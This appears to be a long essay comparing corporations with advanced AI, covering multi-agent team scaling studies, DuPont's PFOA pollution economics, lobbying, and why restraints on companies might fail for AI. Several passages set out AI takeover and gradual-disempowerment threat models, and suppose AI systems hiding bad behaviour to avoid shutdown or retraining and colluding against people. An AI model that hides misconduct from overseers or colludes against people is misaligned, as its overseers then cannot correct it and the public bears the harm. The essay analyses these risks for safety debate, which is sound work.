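| 10 | 131 | 122 | 113 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 126 |

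A thousand people with both handicaps do worse than ten independent thinkers whose manager is always right. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but they suggest that a company may gain more from hiring people who disagree, or from judging their ideas more accurately, than from hiring more people.

Miles illustrates the manager's problem with a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it pretty much won the game. Miles thinks a company playing Go would never have made it, because the experts in charge would have rejected it even if an employee had suggested it. The problem is smaller when ideas are easier to test than to invent. For example, anyone can tell that a rocket design is bad if the rocket explodes, though testing can be expensive.

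### Throughput and latency

Miles divides speed into throughput, which is how much work a system finishes in a given time, and latency, which is how long it takes to finish any one piece. If you post a box of hard disks to a friend, the data takes days to arrive, but a lot of it arrives at once. The post has high throughput and high latency, while an old dial-up internet connection has low throughput and low latency.

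A company can have much higher throughput than any of its members. Ten people can add up a list of a thousand numbers in about a tenth of the time one person needs, because each can take a hundred. But they can't divide up a simulation this way if each step depends on the one before.

Most jobs are a mixture, and computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out the limit. If people can divide a fraction p of a job among n workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

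1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose one lawyer would need 100 days to complete a merger, with 90 spent reading documents and 10 on negotiations that have to happen in order. Ten lawyers could finish in 19 days and ninety in 11, but even a million would still need the 10 days of negotiation.

A company can't respond faster than its members can, because someone still has to read a letter, think about it and reply. It is usually slower, since the reply may need approval from several departments. It can have staff working around the clock, but they think no faster than anyone else.

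Some trading firms are an exception because they let programs make the individual decisions, so they can buy and sell shares within millionths of a second. Miles deliberately leaves companies' use of AI out of his comparison. He expects that a superintelligent program could have both higher throughput and lower latency than people, a combination nobody has yet faced in a general intelligence.

### Whether a company can make itself smarter

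Bostrom's machine might also improve its own mind, then use the better mind to improve itself again. Yudkowsky sees almost nothing like this in companies. Nearly all of a company's intelligence is in its employees' brains, which the company can't redesign. It can train, replace or reorganize people, but he thinks such efforts tend to bog it down in bureaucracy. Few companies have even tried internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Yudkowsky suspects the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

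*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* makes the opposing case, that companies already pay to make themselves smarter, for instance by hiring analysts and funding AI research. The title suggests that this is reassuring, because organizations have done it for a long time without running out of control.

Whether a company's ability can grow without limit through self-improvement depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose a better planning department adds 10% to a company's original ability, and the improved company then finds a way to add another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The company keeps improving, but its total gain never exceeds 20%. If each gain were instead a tenth larger than the one before (10%, 11%, 12.1% and so on), its ability would grow without limit.

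Companies seem to be in the first situation. Readers commenting on the post discussed the physicist Geoffrey West's finding that larger cities produce more per person, whereas larger companies earn less per employee. One reader replied that organizations "rule the world anyway". Another pointed out that diminishing returns mean only that each unit of effort achieves less than the last. Science has had diminishing returns for more than a century and has still transformed the world, because people kept putting more effort into it.

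A company's main obstacle to becoming more intelligent is that each new generation of employees has much the same brains as the last. The history of companies is reassuring about AI only if AI faces the same obstacle, but a developer can replace one AI model with a better one. If an organization's computers count as part of it, AI developers have already begun to improve the part of themselves that thinks.

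### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a web browser, and chooses each step based on the results so far. Developers now often run many agents as a team, so researchers can directly test how much a group of minds gains from adding members.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and task, giving each the same computing budget. Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where one agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, for example, an agent has to look up the recipe, arrange the stones and craft the wall. A team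 split these steps among several agents and used up its budget on messages. Across all six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents, and they tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks.

These results fit Yudkowsky's distinction between airliners and Go well. As in human offices, the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the group. Two agents form one pair, eight form 28, and a thousand form 499,500. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), the number of messages in a run rose from 6.1 with two coding agents to 71.3 with eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the least text per agent when they had about eight members. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, which argued that adding people to a late project makes it later.

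AI teams can be worse than human teams at using their best member's expertise. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. On standard AI tests, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. Human teams usually match an expert once they know who it is. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. Compromising also made the teams hard to sabotage, because it diluted the advice of a member who was trying to mislead them. Present-day agents fall well short of the perfectly coordinated copies of itself that Yudkowsky expected a paperclip maximizer to run.

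Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used the same formula as Miles's model. They gave agents 12 long tasks, such as speeding up a program or writing a formal proof, and kept the best result. Fifty independent agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that a hundred did, so adding more agents helped less and less, much as it does with people. Teams whose members shared notes did better than the formula predicts for separate agents. On a machine-learning task, one agent scored 52.1 on average and the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1, but a team of ten that shared notes averaged 79.0.

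But on all four tasks where they tried it, a single team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Putting one agent in charge of assigning the work generally made teams of ten worse. A company might do better by setting several small groups to work on the same problem and keeping the best answer, but most companies don't have a program that can score every attempt, as these experiments did, so someone would have to recognize the good ideas.

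Whether an AI team is worth using depends on the alternative. *PACE* (2026) pooled earlier studies and found that teams beat repeated attempts by a single model in only 24% of 360 comparisons. But many of the studies used short questions, which leave little work to divide.

Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents and concluded that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. With larger budgets and newer models, developers have since used far bigger teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a thousand agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier effort by dozens of agents and a human researcher had taken 11 days. The newer team had a better model and 47 results left over from the first proof, so its size explains only part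 of the difference. It also shared its work through a database, so the agents didn't have to write to one another separately.

In September 2026 OpenAI used about ten thousand agents to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, as OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains. The work took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

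This looks like a counterexample to the claim about ten thousand physicists and general relativity, but the agents may have been much better than average mathematicians individually. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that human researchers moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another, and that nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it is hard to say how much the number of agents helped. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well, because agents can split a proof into smaller statements and a computer can check each one.

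In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes that extra agents increase AI's speed much more than its intelligence. He therefore doubts that millions of copies of today's models could keep making the breakthroughs needed for runaway self-improvement. He points out that OpenAI increased its use of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per researcher by a factor of 124, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

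Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that AI software is improving faster than the effort needed to improve it is growing, which would put AI in the second situation described above, where each gain leads to a larger one. Forethought accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments, or the time needed to train each new model, might prevent this. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that progress depends on both the total research effort and how much of it can be done at once. Naam's figures could reflect either problem. If a shortage of computer chips was delaying OpenAI's experiments, more agents wouldn't have helped, however clever they were.

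## What restrains companies, and whether it would restrain AI

A company can do serious harm without superhuman intelligence if harming outsiders costs it less than taking care. Societies rely mainly on lawsuits, regulation, and loss of reputation to deter such externalities. When a company's reputation suffers, it can lose customers and its managers can lose their careers.

### When pollution pays

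Suppose a factory can prevent its pollution at a cost of A, and the pollution would do other people harm worth H. Prevention is worthwhile for society as a whole if H is larger than A. The factory's owners, however, compare A with the penalty they expect. This is the sum S that they would have to pay if a court or regulator held them liable, multiplied by the probability p of that happening. If they care only about profit, they will pollute when prevention would have cost less than the harm, as long as

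p × S < A < H

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) quantify this reasoning for the chemical company DuPont. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont made Teflon, the non-stick coating, using a toxic chemical called PFOA, which it released into the air, ground and drinking water around its plant in West Virginia. Lawsuits later uncovered thousands of internal documents that show what executives knew and when.

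In 1984, DuPont executives met to decide what to do about PFOA. People inside the company already knew that it was toxic, didn't break down in the environment and accumulated in human blood, and they had just learned that it had reached the local water supply. The executives could stop using PFOA, install an incinerator to cut emissions, or keep using it and do nothing about the emissions. They chose the last option and doubled production.

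Shapira and Zingales convert all the costs and benefits to their 1984 values, because a dollar due decades later is worth much less than one due immediately.

| | Value in 1984 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion | $100–200 million a year, until 2013 |
| Cost of an incinerator (A) | $19 million | $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run |
| Harm to health (H) | $369 million | Extra cases of six diseases among 70,000 people near the plant |
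| Penalties DuPont eventually paid (S) | About $100 million | More than $1.1 billion, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017 |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It leaves out environmental damage and harm to people who lived farther away, and it uses a value of $3.6 million for each lost life. Even so, the estimated harm was almost twenty times the cost of the incinerator.

DuPont's penalties came decades after its executives met in 1984, so they were worth far less at the time of the meeting. The largest was $670 million, which the company paid in 2017 to settle about 3,500 lawsuits. At the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, that was worth about $31 million when the executives met. If DuPont stood to pay a total of $100 million in 1984 terms, and avoiding the pollution would have cost $19 million, polluting was more profitable as long as the chance of having to pay was below 19%. Had the executives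 expected to pay for all the harm to health, the threshold would have been about 5%.

Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think it was below 19%, because four unlikely things had to happen before DuPont paid so much:

- The family who first sued found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to spot a single mention of PFOA among tens of thousands of documents.
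- DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realizing that opponents could obtain them.
- A West Virginia court had just ruled that people exposed to a dangerous substance could claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team used settlement money to offer residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which led to a study of 65,000 people that linked PFOA to six diseases.

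If each of these had a 50% chance and they were independent, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. Almost any chain of events looks improbable afterward, and some other chain might have exposed DuPont. The emails and blood tests mattered largely because they raised the sum DuPont had to pay, so without them it might still have paid, but less. The documents also don't show anyone doing the calculation. According to the record of the 1984 meeting, the consensus was that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels, and some of the executives may have believed it. Polluting probably benefited DuPont's shareholders, but that doesn't prove DuPont polluted for their sake.

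### Why the deterrents failed

Lawsuits came too late, partly because DuPont made sure that outsiders knew very little about PFOA, and residents can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the chemical's effects, and the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". In 1994 the company numbered the copies of an internal memo on the subject and had the recipients return them for shredding.

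Regulators depended on the same information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped shape, exempted chemicals already in use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could demand tests of these only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held most of that evidence. DuPont reported PFOA under several names. When tests found PFOA above the company's own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, DuPont raised the guideline to 150. It also hired former regulators. Other companies withheld information too. When the EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

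Damage to reputation hardly affected the people responsible. By the time newspapers covered PFOA, the decision-makers of the 1980s had died, retired or gone unmentioned in the coverage. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain. An airline loses passengers the week after a crash, but a company whose chemical slightly raises the risk of kidney cancer twenty years later doesn't suddenly lose customers.

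One case can't show how often this happens. But DuPont was a respected company with a long record of planning ahead and treating its workers well, so it should have been among the easiest to deter.

### How companies influence their regulators

Companies can also try to influence the rules themselves. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute.

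emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains how Meng and Rode identified the companies that stood to lose from the bill. People were betting on the bill's chances in a prediction market at the time. If a company's shares tended to fall when the odds of the bill rose, investors expected the bill to hurt it. Meng and Rode found that lobbying by the likely losers was more effective than lobbying by the likely winners. They calculated that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost of $60 billion in climate damage.

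The 13 points come from a mathematical model of lobbying, and the bill might have failed anyway. Business was also divided, so capital didn't act as a single agent here. Still, the expected damage was about 85 times what both sides spent, and most of it would fall on people who had no lobbyists.

Regulatory capture is harder to measure, because a regulator who favours an industry may sincerely agree with it. Stross's example was one official, Ajit Pai. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied far more decisions, made by the examiners who approve or reject US patent applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and they were also lenient toward other prospective employers. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. Later inventors cited the affected patents less, which suggests that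 the examiners weren't simply rewarding better inventions.

The same may not be true of other regulators. Studies of officials who move into industry reach different conclusions about different agencies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025).

### Grace's argument about corporations

If the restraints on companies are so leaky, it is surprising that companies haven't done far worse. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, uses this as an objection to the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. Near the end of *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) restates that argument with corporations in place of AI systems. It then runs roughly like this:

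1. Corporations tend to pursue goals, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable.
2. Their goals are probably disastrous for people. Nobody knows how to specify a safe goal or reliably give it to a corporation, and most goals are a reason to seek control of everything.
3. Corporations are more capable than individual humans, so they will gain control of the future and ruin it.

Grace says that corporations cause trouble, but few people think they are about to end humanity. An argument "proves too much" if the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion in a similar case, so a step is wrong or something is missing. She expects the reply that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to be dangerous. She answers that the argument about AI must then include these points and show that AI is different.

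Grace thinks existential risk from AI (extinction or some equally permanent disaster) is a reasonable concern, but she doubts that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

Her objection works against anyone who argues that a system is bound to be catastrophic just because it is powerful, misaligned and pursues goals. It is weaker against Bostrom, who said that unlimited acquisition makes sense only for an agent with no serious rivals. Companies have always had rivals, and they are superhuman only at work that many people can share. Whether AI would be more dangerous than companies therefore depends on what has held companies back and whether it would also hold AI back.

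### Four restraints and whether they would work on AI

#### The people inside

Yudkowsky points out on Arbital that even a tobacco company is made up entirely of people, who might object to being turned into paperclips. He can imagine a board of directors making a mistake that kills everyone, including themselves, but companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders at once.

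DuPont's history shows the limits of this restraint. After a study of birth defects, the company immediately moved women of child-bearing age out of the PFOA unit, and it set very low exposure limits for its workers. The record of the 1984 meeting includes no limit for the neighbours. People inside a company will probably stop it from destroying the world, because they live there too, but they are much less likely to stop it from poisoning a town they don't live in.

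An AI system has no human members. Developers can train it to refuse harmful instructions, and it may refuse more readily than an employee who is afraid of losing her job. But this helps only if the training has worked, which people who worry about misalignment doubt. A human workforce is also varied, and one person with a conscience can be enough to restrain a company. The DuPont lawyer who taught colleagues how to avoid leaving a paper trail also complained in emails that the company would rather "save some money" than do the right thing. A thousand copies of one AI model are likely to have the same scruples, so if one doesn't object to an instruction, the others probably won't either.

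#### Personal liability

Managers can go to prison for what they do on a company's behalf. Arbital gives the example of a company that has a rival's chief executive assassinated. The company might gain, but the people who arranged the murder would take most of the risk and receive only part of the benefit. Self-interest therefore restrains managers even if conscience doesn't, though much less when the harm takes thirty years to appear.

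A court can't imprison a program, and a fine wouldn't deter a system that owns nothing. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. The systems would then have something to lose, and they could gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. This might work for a system about as powerful as humans, but one that could take anything by force would have little reason to trade.

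People can also shut an AI system down or retrain it. If either would frustrate the system's goals, it has a reason to behave well, but just as much reason to hide bad behaviour. Like DuPont, it could reduce its expected penalty either by doing less harm or by making discovery less likely.

#### Rivals and governments

A company operates among other companies of its size, larger alliances, governments and the public. These are all made up of humans who think as fast as its own staff and are often just as clever. Yudkowsky considers this a major difference from a paperclip maximizer, which might get so far ahead of everyone else that it no longer has to bargain with them.

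*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that she has picked the wrong test case because governments are more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and several times seem to have come close to using them. They would never let a company own such weapons, though some companies might acquire them if they could. If this is right, companies look fairly safe partly because governments keep them in check.

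The British East India Company is the best example of what can happen when a company isn't restrained. It had its own army, and in 1765 it acquired the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It kept collecting them through the famine of 1769–70, in which more than a million people died. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773, but the Crown didn't take over its territories until 1858.

AI systems could restrain one another in the same way if many of them had similar abilities and different owners. This restraint would fail if one pulled far ahead. Yudkowsky imagines two AI projects that are two months apart when the leader begins to speed up its own research. If it worked fifty times as fast as before, it could make more than eight years' worth of progress in the two months before the other project reached the same point.

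The balance would also fail if the systems worked together against people. Companies sometimes conspire to fix prices, but these conspiracies are fragile because each member can gain by cheating or confessing. Copies of the same model might cooperate more reliably. Even when rivals keep each other from taking over, they don't protect outsiders. The clean paper mill stopped treating its waste water because it had to compete with the dirty one.

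#### Workers and customers

A company's profit comes from money that other people pay, so a company that killed its customers would stop making a profit. A paperclip maximizer's goal is to make paperclips, and it doesn't need anyone to buy them. For now, AI systems also depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips, but they will depend on people less as machines take over more of the work.

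Grace thinks this kind of dependence could last. AI systems don't own property or vote, and people are suspicious of them, so greater intelligence might not be enough to put them in charge. Taking over the world would also require so much effort and so many resources that it is a ridiculous way to achieve most goals. She imagines superintelligent systems that try to maximize Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. In her scenario, people buy far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone never seems like the best way to increase sales.

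That is believable as long as a takeover is difficult. The more capable a system becomes, the easier a takeover is for it, and the less it needs a particular goal to make the attempt worthwhile. Grace agrees that a takeover would probably be easier for an AI system than for her, and says evidence is needed to determine how much easier.

### Disasters that companies have already caused

Some people reject Grace's starting point. Two years after her essay, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* repeated that someone needs to explain why corporations aren't an existential risk. A reader replied in the comments that some of them could be if nobody kept them in check. The reader's examples include the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed 3,787 people and injured more than half a million; leaded petrol, which exposed half of American adults to lead during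 childhood; and Exxon's suppression of its own research on climate change in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

Climate change is the most serious example because the harm is global. It also fits the reasoning about DuPont almost perfectly. There are billions of victims, many of them not yet born, and hardly any could trace a particular flood to a particular company. An oil producer could therefore expect to pay very little for the harm its product did.

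The examples do show that humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of companies' safety than it seems. If companies had posed a 0.1% risk of wiping out humanity in every year since 1844, when Britain made it easy to set up a company, humanity would still have had an 83% chance of reaching 2026.

But the examples aren't enough to support the argument Grace criticizes, whose conclusion is that humans permanently lose control of the future. Most climate scientists don't expect warming to cause that. Governments could still tax or ban fossil fuels, although lobbying makes this less likely. Profit is also only part of the reason for environmental damage. State-owned producers supply much of the world's oil, gas and coal, and the Soviet Union, which had no shareholders, diverted so much river water to grow cotton that most of the Aral Sea dried up. Climate change shows that restraints can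 fail slowly on a global scale, but the worry about AI is mainly that they might fail completely.

Another reader asked why the mechanisms that restrain companies wouldn't also be available for AI. The first reader answered that they might be available but work less well. Multinational companies already pay teams of accountants to find gaps in the tax laws of several countries at once. Anyone with a lot of AI could search every law for gaps at a fraction of the cost. This is a better reply to Grace than the list of disasters, because it gives a reason to expect AI to escape restraints that have worked on companies.

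### Instructions that can't cover everything

The likeness between companies and AI can also help people who design AI. Economists and lawyers have spent decades studying how to get one party to act in another's interest, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, applies that research to AI.

A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation and courts can't verify everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, is incomplete for similar reasons. Its designers manage to write down only a few of the many things they care about.

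Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way and the reward function doesn't mention vases, the robot will knock it over. A human worker would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows what employers generally want, and custom and the law fill in what the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out what a community would read into an instruction.

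Language models have since become good at this, because human writing is full of information about what people expect of one another. But as with Chiang's strawberry machine, knowing what people want is different from caring about it. The worker also has to think about her job and her colleagues' respect, while a robot may have nothing to consider except its reward.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives can make an incomplete contract worse. When an employer can measure only part of a job, paying for that part can draw effort away from the rest. Suppose each box a worker carries is worth $2 to a warehouse, which pays her $1 for it. She can carry 100 boxes a day with care, or 120 if she rushes and breaks $50 worth of goods. Rushing earns her an extra $20 but cuts the warehouse's profit from $100 to $70. A flat wage of $100 a day would remove the temptation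 to rush. Stock options create the same temptation for executives, because the share price is easier to measure than the chemicals in a neighbour's blood.

It is less clear what the equivalent of a flat wage would be for a machine. The worker on a flat wage still carries boxes because she wants to keep her job and perhaps takes some pride in it. A system that received the same reward whatever it did would learn nothing from that reward. Its designers could reward several things at once, or tell it to ask when it is unsure, but they would again have to decide what to write down.

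### Agency law and liability for AI

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, as an estate agent does for a seller. Agents owe their principals duties such as obedience, care and loyalty. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt finds the classic difficulties of this relationship in AI agents too, since they may know more than the people they work for, have a good deal of discretion and may not be loyal. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and punishment. Kolt doubts these will be enough for systems that act very fast and on a huge scale, and whose decisions people can't readily interpret.

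An AI's loyalty to its company can also be dangerous. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars, warns of "AI henchmen" that would break the law for their principals without qualms. It proposes that the law give AI agents duties of their own, and that developers build them to refuse illegal orders. This would restore part of the check a company loses when it no longer needs human employees who might refuse. How much it would achieve depends on what the law requires. A law-following agent at DuPont would have had to report what it knew about PFOA, but no rule in 1984 required an end to the emissions.

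Making AI companies pay for harm has a different weakness, because no company can pay more than it has. Imagine a developer with assets of $10 billion whose product has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose at most its own $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the disaster kills everyone, nobody can sue. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution, awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that the company pays for the risk while it still can. This works only if such near misses happen and someone finds out about them.

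DuPont's example suggests that the hardest part of restraining a company is finding out what it has done. Higher penalties may not help, because they also give companies more reason to hide evidence. Shapira and Zingales prefer measures that bring information out. They suggest letting people who expose pollution sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, as Americans already can over fraud against the government.

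Some recent laws address the problem. A European directive on product liability treats software as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. Claims expire after ten years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear, but DuPont made its largest payment 33 years after the 1984 meeting.

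In September 2025 California enacted a law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents. The law relies on companies to report on themselves, as the Toxic Substances Control Act did, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company that earns billions. But it protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. That protection may restrain companies more than the fines do, since some of the most damaging evidence against DuPont came from its own lawyer.

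## What happens when AI does a company's work

A company that replaces its staff with AI loses the people who might object to its conduct, as DuPont's lawyer did, but it keeps its owners, its charter and its need for money. It could then pursue its goal at a machine's speed, and the corporation and the AI would no longer be separate things to compare.

### Companies that no longer need people

Scott Alexander described the extreme case in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The batteries' inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The batteries help a mother drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the money or the batteries for some other reason.

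The company then replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program. An investment fund run by software buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change makes business sense, but by the end the company benefits nobody.

Alexander has trouble explaining how a whole economy could end up like this. He imagines a steel company that buys only mining robots and a robot company that buys only steel. They could trade with each other forever and cover the universe with steel and robots. But the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones have to sell to those companies, and people provide the original money. Nobody would pay to create such a loop, so he thinks one could form only by accident.

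Such accidents happen on a small scale. Alexander mentions two booksellers' programs that raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million, which neither seller wanted. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times the first's, so both prices rose by about 27% each round. At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds.

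He also suspects that a company's purpose could get lost in a long supply chain. Suppose each company does 99% of what its customer needs. A supplier a hundred steps from any human would then serve only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original purpose.

Alexander's automated companies would also be hard to regulate. He imagines a ride-hailing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and pays anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but it would have to arrest every driver and passenger to close the business. He doesn't expect this future, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone had built a whole economy around AI.

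### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software companies sell a program that advises managers, and it soon manages staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Heavily automated companies in construction, materials and utilities start trading mostly with one another, and they adopt digital currencies because banks are too slow. Critch calls this network the production web.

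Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Under American competition law, harm mainly means harm to consumers, which is hard to prove when goods are cheap and plentiful. By the time people realize the companies aren't working for human survival, they depend on the companies' factories, which are too well defended to shut down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

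Critch tells three versions of the story. Companies automate managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, the banks automate too and keep up with the other companies. All three end the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives them. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Correcting a single company would therefore achieve little. Critch wants developers to give each AI better goals, but also to reduce the competitive pressure and help companies make agreements with one another.

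Other researchers objected that an AI which faithfully served its shareholders would also automate everything and produce as efficiently as possible, but would then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, including oxygen. Critch replied that the board would gradually stop checking the AI's decisions, because the checks slowed the company down and rivals had given them up. The AI would be following the board's order to go faster, even as the company moved away from what the board would have chosen. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but none could do so alone without falling behind its rivals.

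His reply explains how companies could make many small decisions that nobody wanted. It is less convincing about the ending, because even a busy board would make time to address a problem as serious as running out of oxygen.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the most systematic version of the argument in January 2025, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the fact that markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But it also happens because these systems can't run without human work and thought. For the economy, the argument goes roughly as follows:

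1. Companies need workers, who have to be fed, housed and educated. They also need customers, most of whom get their money from wages. Markets therefore produce much that is useful to people, even if few companies care about human welfare.
2. AI becomes able to do almost all work, including management, more cheaply than people. A company that keeps its human staff has higher costs than its rivals, so even reluctant owners replace them.
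3. Wages fall, and people's spending shrinks compared with that of companies and governments. Producers turn to what the remaining buyers want, such as data centres and power stations.
4. AI systems also decide what to buy, build and lend, and they do so too fast for people to follow. People can't correct decisions that they don't understand.
5. In the end people may become poorer in absolute terms, because machines outbid them for land and energy.

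Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they can't ignore the public completely. A government that collected its taxes from AI companies and used AI for its paperwork and defence would have much less reason to listen to the public. Political scientists have long described a milder form of this in some oil-rich states, whose rulers can rely on oil revenue instead of taxes. AI companies could also spend their money lobbying for laws that made them even richer.

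Culture might change in a similar way. People now write most of the songs, news and arguments that other people take in, and an idea that ruins everyone who believes it tends not to spread far. If AI came to produce most of this material, a movement that told people to hand more decisions to AI would no longer weaken itself by making its members useless at work. Voters who had absorbed such ideas would be less likely to demand that the government step in.

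In this argument, people lose control because many separate systems stop depending on them. No machine needs to deceive anybody or have a plan, whereas Bostrom's machine takes over because it has one.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that hardly anyone in this scenario fights back. He says it includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may therefore strike, or vote for a ban, long before AI can replace them. Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but strikes work because employers need the strikers, so they would become less effective as AI took over more jobs.

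### Who would own the machines

A more damaging objection, from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people would still own the companies. If human labour became worthless and AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If the AI systems did earn wages, developers could run so many copies that their pay would fall to little more than the cost of electricity, and governments could tax the rest. People with money would also decide which songs and news sites succeeded, whoever wrote the material.

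The result would be extreme inequality. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of all shares, so most families could not replace their wages with dividends. But not everybody would lose power. According to the post, it is unclear how this process would disempower the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the largest AI companies. If their AI advisers were honest, these leaders would learn of the danger in time. Since there are only a few dozen such leaders, they could probably agree to prevent it. The post's estimate is that all humans losing power after developers have solved alignment is roughly a tenth as likely as a takeover by misaligned AI or by a small group of people.

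*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes the idea that humanity could live comfortably on its investments. A share is only a legal claim, and it has value because courts and police enforce it. If AI systems ran the courts, the police and the companies, shareholders would depend on those systems to keep paying them.

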